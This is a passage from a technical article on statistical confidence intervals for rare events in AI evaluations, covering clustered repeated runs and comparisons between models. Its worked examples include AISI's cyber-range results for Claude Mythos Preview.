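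Arawjo simulates more extreme success rates, as far as 2% and 98%. The simulations also include "zero-inflated" scores, which are continuous scores between 0 and 1, with 70% of them exactly zero. These don't test behaviours that almost never occur, because a sample of 15 such scores is all zeros only about 0.5% of the time.

The Wald interval performed better on real benchmark results than in the simulations, with average coverage of 90.6% compared with 82.6%. Average Wilson coverage on the benchmark results was 95.8%. Wald coverage was probably higher on the benchmarks because fewer of their scores were very close to 0% or 100%. An evaluator who judged the Wald interval from ordinary benchmarks would therefore underestimate how often it misses the true rate for rare behaviours.

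### Exact coverage at a true rate of 1%

For a single rate from independent trials, simulation is unnecessary. A short Python function can calculate the exact coverage from the binomial probabilities:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom, binomtest

def coverage(p, n, method):
    total = 0
    for k in range(n + 1):
        ci = binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(0.95, method=method)
        if ci.low <= p <= ci.high:
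            total += binom.pmf(k, n, p)
    return total

coverage(0.01, 100, "wilson")  # about 0.921
coverage(0.01, 100, "exact")   # about 0.982 (Clopper–Pearson)
```

At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 100 has no events 36.6% of the time, one event 37.0%, two events 18.5% and three events 6.1%. The table compares seven 95% intervals and also gives their coverage at a true rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Event counts whose interval contains 1% | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 0.1% |
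|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 to 5 | 63.3% | 9.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1 to 5 | 63.3% | 9.5% |
| Wilson | 0 to 2 | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0 to 2 | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0 to 3 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap, one pair | 0 to 4 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The coverage figure for the percentile bootstrap includes samples whose lower limit is exactly the true rate of 1%, which happens with four or five events. BCa coverage cannot exceed 63.4% at this true rate because BCa gives no usable interval for samples without events.

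When the Wald interval misses the true rate, the sample nearly always has no events. The Wilson interval misses it only in samples with three or more events. With three events in 100 trials, the Wilson interval's lower limit is 1.03%, just above the true rate.

The difference between 92.1% and 98.2% is therefore no reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson to Wilson for a result of 0 in 100. Both figures hardly change with 1,000 trials and a true rate of 0.1%, because the expected number of events is still one.

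### Where the recommendations differ

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for a single rate, as does Arawjo. Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull because it is simple, needs little computation and had high coverage in her simulations, but she considers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson reasonable alternatives.

For F1, Anglin recommends the pseudo-count bootstrap. In simulations where 10% of texts belonged to the positive class, the percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, while the pseudo-count version almost always had about 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow, but they recommend a Bayesian interval instead. The two methods are similar because both add one artificial case to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label.

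For simple rates, Anglin found that intervals with one artificial pair had at least 95% coverage in all her tests and were no wider than BCa intervals. With two pairs, she reports that coverage sometimes fell to 25% in samples of fewer than 50. The 25% figure is probably a misprint, because exact calculation gives about 80% or more at the same rates and sample sizes.

When there are no events, the recommended methods give different upper limits:

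| Method | Upper limit for 0/100 | Chance of no events at that limit | Trials without an event needed for a limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bootstrap, one pair | 2.9% | 5.0% | 299 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.6% | 2.5% | 368 |
| Wilson | 3.7% | 2.3% | 381 |
| Agresti–Coull | 4.4% | 1.1% | 460 |

The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson hardly matters here. Agresti–Coull needs 79 more trials than Wilson to support the same claim, and its simpler formula hardly justifies them if each trial is a long agent run. The pseudo-count bootstrap needs the fewest trials, but no fewer than the exact one-sided bound, which has the same 5% chance of error.

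## Repeated runs and related prompts

Evaluators often run each prompt several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 prompts 20 times each and never sees a harmful act. If the 1,000 runs were independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0% to 0.38%. But runs of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, so these 1,000 runs can provide much less information than 1,000 independent trials.

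A cluster is a group of trials that are likely to share an outcome. The 20 runs of one prompt form a cluster, and so do 20 rewordings of one request. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several questions about the same passage of text.

In an extreme case, 2% of prompts of a given kind trigger the harmful act on every run and the other 98% never do, so the true rate is 2%. If 1,000 runs are spread over 50 randomly chosen prompts, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the dangerous prompts and every run is clean. With 1,000 independent trials at the same true rate, the chance of a clean result would be about two in a billion.

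### Claims about these prompts and about new ones

If the claim concerns only the 50 prompts in the test, the evaluator can use all 1,000 runs. Each prompt then has its own fixed rate, and the runs are independent provided that the system keeps no memory or cache between them. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the average rate across these prompts is 0.30%, which may be enough for a fixed list of known attacks. The bound on the worst prompt's rate is much higher, at 13.9%, because each prompt had only 20 clean runs.

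If the claim concerns new prompts of the same kind, the 50 prompts are themselves a sample. The evaluator could keep the first run of each prompt and ignore the other 950 runs. The remaining 50 independent trials, with no events, give an exact upper bound of 5.8%, which is valid however strongly the runs of a prompt are correlated. The other 950 runs can lower this bound only if the evaluator knows something about the correlation.

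Anglin says the choice depends on whether the classifier will be applied to texts beyond those from which the labelled data came. Most safety claims likewise extend beyond the tested prompts, because users will write others. The calculation also assumes that the tested prompts are a random sample of the prompts users will write. In a 2026 study of repeated runs, engineers at the job-search company Indeed warn that with a curated test set, the interval only measures sensitivity to the particular items chosen.

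### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

The correlation ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if each prompt always or never produces the event. A prompt that has produced the event once will produce it again on the next run with probability p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the true rate. When the event is rare, this is roughly ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 means that such a prompt will produce the event again on about one rerun in ten.

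The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the cost of clustering by the design effect. This is the variance of the observed rate divided by the variance that the same number of independent trials would give. With B runs of each prompt, it is

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give as much information. With 20 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 1,000 runs give about as much information as 149 independent trials.

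*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adjusts the Wilson interval for clustering by replacing n with the effective sample size. If the 1,000 runs had produced 40 events, the ordinary Wilson interval would be 3.0% to 5.4%. With ρ = 0.3, the adjusted interval would be 1.8% to 8.5%.

Korn and Graubard made the same kind of change to the Clopper–Pearson interval in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998). They calculate the effective size from the estimated variance of the observed rate:

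effective size = p̂(1 − p̂) / estimated variance of p̂

They also reduce the effective size because that variance is estimated from a limited number of clusters. In the version Anglin uses, the evaluator multiplies the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding point of the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. This reduces the effective size by about 5% with 50 prompts and by half with five.

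### Why a clean sample gives no estimate

When no run produces the event, the observed rate and its estimated variance are both zero, so Korn and Graubard's formula for the effective sample size becomes 0/0. If the evaluator already knows ρ, the effective size is still n divided by the design effect, because p̂(1 − p̂) cancels out. But evaluators normally estimate ρ from the same data. The usual estimate compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them, and both are zero, so it is also 0/0. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, are calculated from products of the outcomes' deviations from the mean. These deviations are all zero, so the standard error is too.

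A single event is not enough to estimate ρ. If one of the 1,000 runs produces the event, the usual estimate of ρ is exactly 0, whatever the true correlation. The estimated effective size is then 1,000, and the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 0.56%. An evaluator who assumed ρ = 0.3 after seeing no events but estimated ρ after seeing one would therefore report a smaller upper limit for one event (0.56%) than for none (2.5%).

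Survey agencies face the same difficulty. Under its published standards, the US National Center for Health Statistics decides whether to print a percentage based on the sample size and the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval. According to a presentation from the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, the rule for zero events is to calculate the interval from the actual sample size and then flag the result for review by an official, who may suppress it.

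The Stata command in *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) applies this rule. A survey of visits to doctors included 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44, none by a patient with congestive heart failure. The command sets the effective size to 376, reports an interval from 0% to 0.98%, and flags the result for review. In another subgroup from the same survey, 440 visits had an effective size of only 119. With the same design effect, the men's upper limit would be about 3.6%.

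The rule therefore assumes that no information was lost in the one case where the loss can't be estimated from the data. This is tolerable when an expert reviews every such result, but an evaluator who copied the calculation without the review would be treating the 1,000 runs as independent.

### Limits under assumed correlations

Since the data cannot supply ρ, the evaluator has to assume a value, or several. For 50 prompts with 20 clean runs each, the upper limits are as follows:

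| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective size | 95% Wilson upper limit | One-sided exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 1.1% | 0.86% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |

The highest Wilson limit is almost 19 times the lowest, although the data are the same.

The limits in the middle rows are slightly conservative. The effective size matches the variance of the observed rate, but the limit after a clean result depends on the chance of seeing no events. For a rare behaviour with a known ρ, that chance is no higher than the effective size implies, so the limit tends to be too high. The main risk is choosing too small a ρ.

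One way to choose ρ is to borrow it from a similar evaluation in which the event did occur. In survey planning, *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* suggests taking the design effect from earlier studies. Borrowing the correlation is safer, because the design effect also depends on cluster size. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* shows how to calculate one from the other. A design effect of 2 in a survey with clusters of 30 implies ρ = (2 − 1)/(30 − 1), or about 0.03. With 20 runs per prompt, the same correlation would give a design effect of about 1.7.

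For a rare behaviour, the evaluator can also measure recurrence directly if an earlier version of the model sometimes misbehaved. They can rerun the prompt behind each recorded event, and the share of reruns in which the behaviour happens again estimates ρ for the earlier model. A jailbreak that works almost every time would give a value near 1, while a prompt that only occasionally triggers the behaviour would give a much lower one.

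A borrowed value of ρ can be badly wrong. Indeed's engineers ran five models five times on the same 1,351 mathematics questions and compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ρ for the difference in correctness was 0.02 with Qwen 3 8B and 0.89 with Gemma 3 12B. These are correlations of a difference between two prompting methods, so an evaluator shouldn't borrow them, but they show how much ρ can vary between models on the same questions.

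It is therefore better to report limits for a range of correlations than for one borrowed value. An evaluator whose best comparison gave ρ = 0.1 could report a limit of 1.1% for that value, 2.5% if ρ is 0.3, and 7.1% if the runs of a prompt always agree. Only a limit based on the number of prompts holds without any assumption about ρ.

Using more prompts avoids most of the problem. The table shows Wilson limits for three ways of spending 1,000 runs, all without an event:

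| Design | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 20 runs each | 0.38% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs each | 0.38% | 0.53% | 0.84% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Extra runs of the same prompts have a limited benefit, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ. With 50 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the upper limit could not fall below 2.3%, however many clean runs were added. New prompts can keep increasing the effective sample size, provided that they are independent and not rewordings of the old ones.

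### Resampling prompts with all their runs

The ordinary bootstrap redraws single trials, so it ignores clusters. There are two common alternatives:

- the cluster bootstrap draws whole prompts with replacement and keeps all the runs of each chosen prompt
- the hierarchical bootstrap draws prompts in the same way, and then redraws the runs within each chosen prompt.

Indeed's engineers compared these and other methods on a simulated classifier with four labels and a true accuracy of 70%. They simulated 2,000 evaluations for each design. With 200 inputs, the 95% intervals for accuracy performed as follows:

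| Method | Runs per input | Coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| One run drawn from each chosen input | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Most common answer for each input | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 |

The last method fails because it measures the accuracy of the most common of several answers instead of the accuracy of a single answer. The most common answer is right more often, so the interval is centred on a higher accuracy. Counting a prompt as harmful only when most of its runs are harmful changes the quantity in a similar way, and can miss behaviour that occurs only occasionally.

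Indeed recommends the cluster bootstrap. The recommendation is sound for results like those in the simulation, which had at least 100 inputs, an accuracy far from 0% and 100%, and a correlation of only about 0.025. A simple normal approximation based on the average for each input did equally well, with 94.7% coverage.

### Anglin's simulations of texts from the same person

Anglin tested smaller samples and a higher success rate. She simulated a classifier whose accuracy varied from person to person, with a mean of 90%, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Each sample had 5 to 50 people, who each contributed either about 3 or about 30 texts.

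Ignoring the clusters did the most harm with 30 texts per person, where the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals had coverage close to 95% in both designs when they used the effective sample size and the correction for the number of people. The adjusted Wald interval's coverage was still too low with three texts per person.

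Anglin also adapted the pseudo-count bootstrap to clusters by adding one artificial person with one success and one failure. The table gives coverage for 20 people with about 30 texts each:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective size only | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective size and correction for number of people | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with artificial person | 91.7% |
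| Hierarchical bootstrap with artificial person | 94.7% |

Without the artificial person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage with 30 texts per person, and its coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With three texts per person, adding the artificial person brought coverage close to 95%. Anglin prefers this version in that case because its intervals are narrower than the hierarchical ones.

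The number of clusters probably explains most of the apparent disagreement between Anglin and Indeed about the cluster bootstrap. Resampling clusters understates the variance when there are few of them. The hierarchical bootstrap adds variation within clusters, which makes up for the shortfall in Anglin's small samples but is unnecessary in Indeed's larger ones.

Anglin's simulations provide little evidence about rates close to 0% or 100%. If five people contributed exactly three texts each, all 15 classifications would be correct about 24% of the time, making it impossible to estimate ρ. With ten people, this would happen 6% of the time, and with 30 texts per person, it would almost never happen.

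### Bootstraps when every cluster is clean

If all 20 runs of each of the 50 prompts are clean, the cluster bootstrap can only resample clean prompts. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples runs within each prompt, but those runs are all clean too. Both methods therefore give an interval from 0% to 0%, as the ordinary bootstrap does.

Adding an artificial prompt with one event and one non-event gives the interval some width, but far too little. In the cluster bootstrap, the resample at the 97.5th percentile contains three copies of the artificial prompt and 48 real ones. It has 3 events in 966 runs, so the upper limit is 0.31%. The hierarchical version gives about 0.41%. Both limits are close to those for 1,000 independent trials, because a sample with no events contains no information about how strongly real events would cluster.

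In the extreme case where 2% of prompts always trigger the act, 36% of evaluations would produce these limits, and all of these limits would be below the true rate. Anglin's good results for the artificial person therefore do not apply to a clean sample with many runs per prompt.

The limit also depends on how the evaluator calculates the rate. If they average the prompts' rates instead of pooling the runs, the artificial prompt has a rate of 50% and counts as much as a real prompt with 20 runs. The cluster bootstrap's upper limit is then 2.9% instead of 0.31%. When every prompt has the same number of runs, both methods give the same observed rate.

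### A Bayesian model of clustered outcomes

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered benchmarks with a beta-binomial model. Each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around an overall rate θ:

- θ has a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1)
- d, which controls how similar the tasks are, has a Gamma(1, 1) prior
- the rate of task t comes from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))
- the number of successes in task t is binomial with that rate.

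The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d), so a small d means strong clustering. To calculate an interval for θ, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors and weight each pair by the probability of the data under that pair. They then resample the pairs using these weights and take percentiles of the resampled θ values.

In their simulations, this was the only method with about the right coverage at every sample size. Coverage was too low for intervals that ignored the clusters, and clustered standard errors also gave incorrect coverage in small samples. The Bayesian intervals also did well when the true overall rates were fixed or came from a distribution other than the uniform prior. But in the tests with fixed rates, d still came from the model's Gamma(1, 1) prior, so those tests do not show how well the intervals perform when real prompts cluster more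 or less than the prior implies.

After a clean result, that prior largely determines the upper limit. These limits come from numerical integration of the model for 50 prompts with 20 clean runs each, keeping the uniform prior for θ:

| Assumption about clustering | Upper limit of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| ρ fixed at 0.1 | 0.68% |
| ρ fixed at 0.3 | 1.3% |
| d exponential with mean 10 | 2.7% |
| d from Gamma(1, 1), as in Bowyer and colleagues | 4.3% |
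| ρ uniform between 0 and 1 | 4.4% |
| ρ fixed at 1 | 7.0% |

The Gamma(1, 1) prior assumes strong clustering. It puts 63% of its probability on correlations above 0.5 and about 0.01% on correlations below 0.1. After the clean result, the probability of a correlation above 0.5 rises to 81%, even though every outcome was the same. This happens because strong clustering makes a clean sample more likely when the true rate is relatively high, and such rates are plausible under the uniform prior for θ.

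Even the exponential prior with mean 10, under which the median correlation is about 0.13, gives an upper limit of 2.7%, four times the limit for a correlation fixed at 0.1. The upper limit depends mostly on the strong correlations that the prior allows, because a clean sample is likely at a true rate of 2% or 3% only if the correlation is strong.

The model is useful because it averages over many correlations instead of relying on one. An evaluator who uses it after a clean result should state the prior for d, show the upper limit under at least one other prior, and use far more than 10,000 draws. With 10,000 draws in this example, most have rates too high to explain a clean sample, and the rest carry about as much information as 160 draws from the posterior, so the upper limit would change noticeably from one calculation to the next.

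## Averages over tasks and differences between models

Many evaluations report an average over unlike tasks, a graded score or the difference between two models, rather than a single success rate. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas don't apply directly to these results. The bootstrap can handle almost any statistic, but it needs outcomes that vary and enough units to resample.

### Where the bootstrap is useful

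AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon, which is the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon is estimated from success rates on tasks of many lengths, so binomial formulas for confidence intervals don't apply to it. AISI instead resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times and used the spread of the resulting horizons as error bars.

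Success rates near 100% also make time horizons hard to estimate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every run. The upper error bar for its time horizon is very large because the data contain almost no failures to show at what task length its success rate drops below 80%. Resampling also can't add kinds of long tasks that the suite lacks, and AISI notes that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

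Graded scores, such as the share of steps completed, usually vary even when no run succeeds completely. The percentile bootstrap works fairly well for them in larger samples. In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores between 0 and 1, the bootstrap's average coverage was 86.2% with 15 scores and 94.0% with 100. A t interval on the log-odds scale had about 95% coverage at every sample size.

If every graded score is zero, the bootstrap interval again has zero width, and Arawjo's package switches to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The switch is reasonable because the average of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed the share of scores above zero. With 20 scores of zero, that share has an upper limit of 16.8%, so the same limit applies to the average.

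The same problem affects ratios such as F1. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 100 texts in a set, 10 of which are harmful. Its F1 is 100%, and so is the F1 of every resample that contains a harmful text, so the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for F1 gives an interval of about 76% to 99%.

### Ten scenarios with ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios ten times each. Nine scenarios have no events and the tenth has five, so the average rate is 5%. Three common methods give very different intervals:

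| Method | 95% interval | Quantity it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Resample whole scenarios | 0% to 15% | The average rate over new scenarios of the same kind |
| Resample runs within each scenario | 2% to 8% | The average rate over these ten scenarios |
| Wilson interval for 5 events in 100 runs | 2.2% to 11.2% | The common rate of 100 independent trials |

When the evaluator resamples scenarios, each copy of the tenth scenario adds 5 percentage points to the average. A resample contains no copies of it 35% of the time, at most two copies 93% of the time, and at most three copies 98.7% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 0% to 15%.

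The upper limit of 15% is probably too low, because there were only ten scenarios and only one had any events. The usual estimate of the intraclass correlation is 0.44, which gives an effective sample size of 20. The Wilson interval for a rate of 5% is then 0.9% to 23.6%, or 0.7% to 27.6% with the correction for the small number of scenarios. Both intervals still depend heavily on the one scenario that had events.

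When the evaluator resamples runs within scenarios, only the tenth scenario's count can change. It falls between 2 and 8 about 98% of the time, or 2% to 8% of all 100 runs. Ten runs redrawn from ten clean runs are always clean, so the other nine scenarios add nothing to the variance, as if their true rates were exactly zero.

But after 90 clean runs, the exact 95% upper bound on the average rate in those nine scenarios is still 3.3%. A rate that high would add 3 points to the average for all ten, and the interval from 2% to 8% leaves this uncertainty out.

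The pooled Wilson interval would be appropriate if every run used a separate, randomly chosen scenario. It is also reasonable for a claim about these ten scenarios alone. The interval is usually somewhat too wide for that claim, because the total number of events varies less than the binomial model predicts when fixed scenarios have different rates. It also allows for events in the nine scenarios where none were observed. The interval is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

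### Two models tested independently

Suppose model A produces a harmful act in 3 of 50 trials and model B in 0 of 50. The trials for each model are independent, and the models see different prompts. The observed difference is 6 percentage points. The Wald interval for a difference adds the two estimated variances:

(p̂A − p̂B) ± 1.96 × √( p̂A(1 − p̂A)/50 + p̂B(1 − p̂B)/50 )

Model B's variance is zero, so the interval includes no uncertainty about model B. It runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points.

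Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval, published in 1998, replaces these variances with distances taken from the two Wilson intervals. Write the interval for model A as lA to uA and the interval for model B as lB to uB:

| Model | Observed rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| B | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |

The distance from an observed rate to its limit is roughly 1.96 standard errors, so its square stands in for 1.96² times the variance. The difference A − B is smallest when A's true rate is low and B's is high. The lower limit therefore uses the distance down to A's lower limit and the distance up to B's upper limit:

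lower limit = (p̂A − p̂B) − √( (p̂A − lA)² + (uB − p̂B)² )

upper limit = (p̂A − p̂B) + √( (uA − p̂A)² + (p̂B − lB)² )

For the lower limit, the distances are 3.9 and 7.1 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 8.1, and 6 minus 8.1 is −2.1. For the upper limit, the distances are 10.2 and 0, so the square root is 10.2, and 6 plus 10.2 is 16.2. Newcombe's interval is therefore −2.1 to 16.2 points.

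The Wald and Newcombe intervals both include zero here, but with one more event only the Newcombe interval does. For 4 events against none, the Wald interval is 0.5 to 15.5 points and the Newcombe interval is −0.6 to 18.8. The two-sided Fisher exact test, which uses exact probabilities for the two counts, gives a p-value of 0.12, so the Wald interval indicates a difference on too little evidence.

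Checking whether the two separate Wilson intervals overlap leads to the opposite error. For 7 events against none, the intervals are 7.0% to 26.2% and 0% to 7.1%, which overlap slightly, but Newcombe's interval for the difference is 4.0 to 26.2 percentage points, which excludes zero.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that Newcombe's method is better than the Wald interval, but recommend a Bayesian interval because they consider Newcombe's harder to implement and say that standard libraries lack it. The Python library statsmodels does include it:

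```python
from statsmodels.stats.proportion import confint_proportions_2indep

confint_proportions_2indep(3, 50, 0, 50, method="newcomb", compare="diff")
# about -0.021 to 0.162
```

### No events for either model

If two models each have 0 events in 50 trials, the bootstrap and Wald intervals for the difference run from 0 to 0. An evaluator who trusted either interval would conclude that the two models have exactly the same rate.

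Newcombe's interval for the difference is −7.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Each limit depends only on one model's upper Wilson limit, because the distance between the other model's observed rate and its lower Wilson limit is zero. The Bayesian method with uniform priors gives about −5.6 to 5.6 points.

This matters when a developer claims that a new model is no worse than the old one. Suppose the developer wants to rule out an increase of more than 1 percentage point in the event rate. If neither model has any events, Newcombe's upper limit for the increase depends only on the number of trials of the new model, and it falls below 1 point at 381 trials. Extra trials of the old model would lower only the limit on how much the new model has improved.

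### Two models tested on the same items

Evaluators often give models A and B the same prompts. The results are then paired, and each prompt falls into one of four groups: both models produce the event, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The observed difference in rates is the number of A-only prompts minus the number of B-only prompts, divided by the total number of prompts.

A paired analysis is often more precise because both models tend to find the same prompts easy or hard. Miller gives this formula for the standard error of the difference:

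√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. But if one model has no events, its standard error is zero, so the correlation term disappears and pairing doesn't reduce the variance. For 3 events against none on the same 50 prompts, the paired Wald interval is −0.6 to 12.6 percentage points, the same as for independent trials.

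The Bonett–Price interval is a simple correction to the paired Wald interval. As *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) explains, it adds one to each of the two counts on which the methods disagree and then applies the Wald formula. If b prompts are A-only and c are B-only, the evaluator calculates

a₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and a₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

and the interval is

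(a₁ − a₂) ± 1.96 × √( (a₁ + a₂ − (a₁ − a₂)²)/(n + 2) )

The table compares it with the methods for independent trials:

| Method | 3/50 against 0/50 (points) | 0/50 against 0/50 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.6 to 12.6 | 0 to 0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 14.0 | 0 to 0 |
| Newcombe, independent trials | −2.1 to 16.2 | −7.1 to 7.1 |
| Bonett–Price, same prompts | −2.5 to 14.1 | −5.3 to 5.3 |

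The Bonett–Price interval depends only on the prompts where the models disagree. If both models produce the event on the same 25 of 50 prompts, the interval is still −5.3 to 5.3 points. Treating the two models' results as independent would widen it to −18.9 to 18.9 points, so pairing narrows the interval most when both models produce events.

With no disagreements, ±5.3 points is slightly too narrow. If only model A ever produced the event, and did so on 5.3% of prompts, there would be no disagreements in 50 prompts about 6.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% interval allows. The exact one-sided bound is safer. The difference between two models can't be larger than the share of prompts on which they disagree, and after 0 disagreements in 50 prompts the 95% upper bound on that share is 5.8%. An interval of ±5.8 points therefore has guaranteed 95% coverage if the prompts are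 independent.

Software that uses the bootstrap for paired differences will not give this result. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for a single binary rate. For paired comparisons, it reports a bootstrap interval and McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models agree on every item, every bootstrap resample gives a difference of zero, so the interval has zero width.

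If one model has no events, the other must have at least six for McNemar's exact test to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With 50 prompts, the Bonett–Price interval for the difference also excludes zero only if the other model has at least six events.

### Bonett–Price or a Bayesian interval

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons. They give each language model's success rate a uniform prior and link the two models' answers through a correlation whose prior mean is positive. In their simulations, all the non-Bayesian methods, including central limit theorem and bootstrap intervals, had coverage well below the nominal level in small samples. The paper doesn't discuss the Bonett–Price interval.

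Arawjo did compare the two, and chose Bonett–Price as the default. These are the averages over the simulated paired comparisons, except for the column with the lowest coverage:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (points) | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 | 2.3% | 25.6% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 | 1.6% | 22.9% |
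| Bayesian, from Bowyer and colleagues | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 1.2% | 20.4% |

A false positive is an interval that excludes zero when the models have the same true rate. Power is the share of real differences for which the interval excludes zero.

The Bayesian method detected real differences more often, while Bonett–Price had fewer false positives and a higher minimum coverage. Both methods' false-positive rates were below the 5% that a 95% interval allows. The gap in minimum coverage is weak evidence because Arawjo simulated each combination 300 times, which gives a coverage figure near 90% a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the minimum of many such figures is especially sensitive to chance.

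Arawjo's finding that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items is a stronger argument for Bonett–Price. As in the model of clustered outcomes, too few of the method's 10,000 draws from the prior probably fit the data. More draws should help, but Bonett–Price doesn't use random draws at all.

The bootstrap's low rate of false positives is misleading. When two models agree on every item, its interval for the difference contains only zero, which counts as correct if their true rates are the same but is always wrong if they differ. In one of Arawjo's scenarios, only one model passes on 8% of items, both pass on 2% and neither passes on the rest. With 15 items, the models would agree on every item 29% of the time.

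### Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 10.8% to 60.3%.

Before comparing this with earlier models, the reader needs to check how many attempts they had and how much computation each attempt could use. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The earlier models had fewer attempts at that budget in most cases:

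| Earlier models | Attempts at up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 each |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | None (10 each at up to 10 million) |

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from this network, also describes five independent runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Runs with 10 million tokens can't be fairly compared with these, because models kept making progress as the budget increased.

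All the models attacked the same network, but their runs are not pairs, because one model's first run has no particular connection to another's. Newcombe's interval for independent trials is therefore the right one:

| Comparison with Mythos Preview (3/10) | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| One earlier model with 0/10 | −3.8 to 60.3 |
| One earlier model with 0/5 | −17.5 to 60.3 |
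| Six earlier models together, 0/40 | 8.9 to 60.3 |

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview has a higher completion rate than the average for the six earlier models, weighted by their attempts. But the result does not establish that its rate is higher than that of any particular earlier model. The Wald interval would suggest otherwise, since it puts the difference between 3/10 and 0/10 at 1.6 to 58.4 percentage points.

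Separate claims about all six models would need even wider intervals. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each of six intervals from 95% to 99.1%. In simulations with binary scores, the lowest coverage for a whole set of intervals was 92.3% with this correction and 48.3% with a joint bootstrap correction.

The number of steps a model completes gives more information than whether it completes them all. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The scores vary between runs, so an evaluator could bootstrap a confidence interval for the difference, although ten runs per model is a small sample. The shaded bands in AISI's chart show the lowest and highest runs, so they can't replace that interval. Such a range tends to widen with more runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations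 with five runs and 3.1 with ten.

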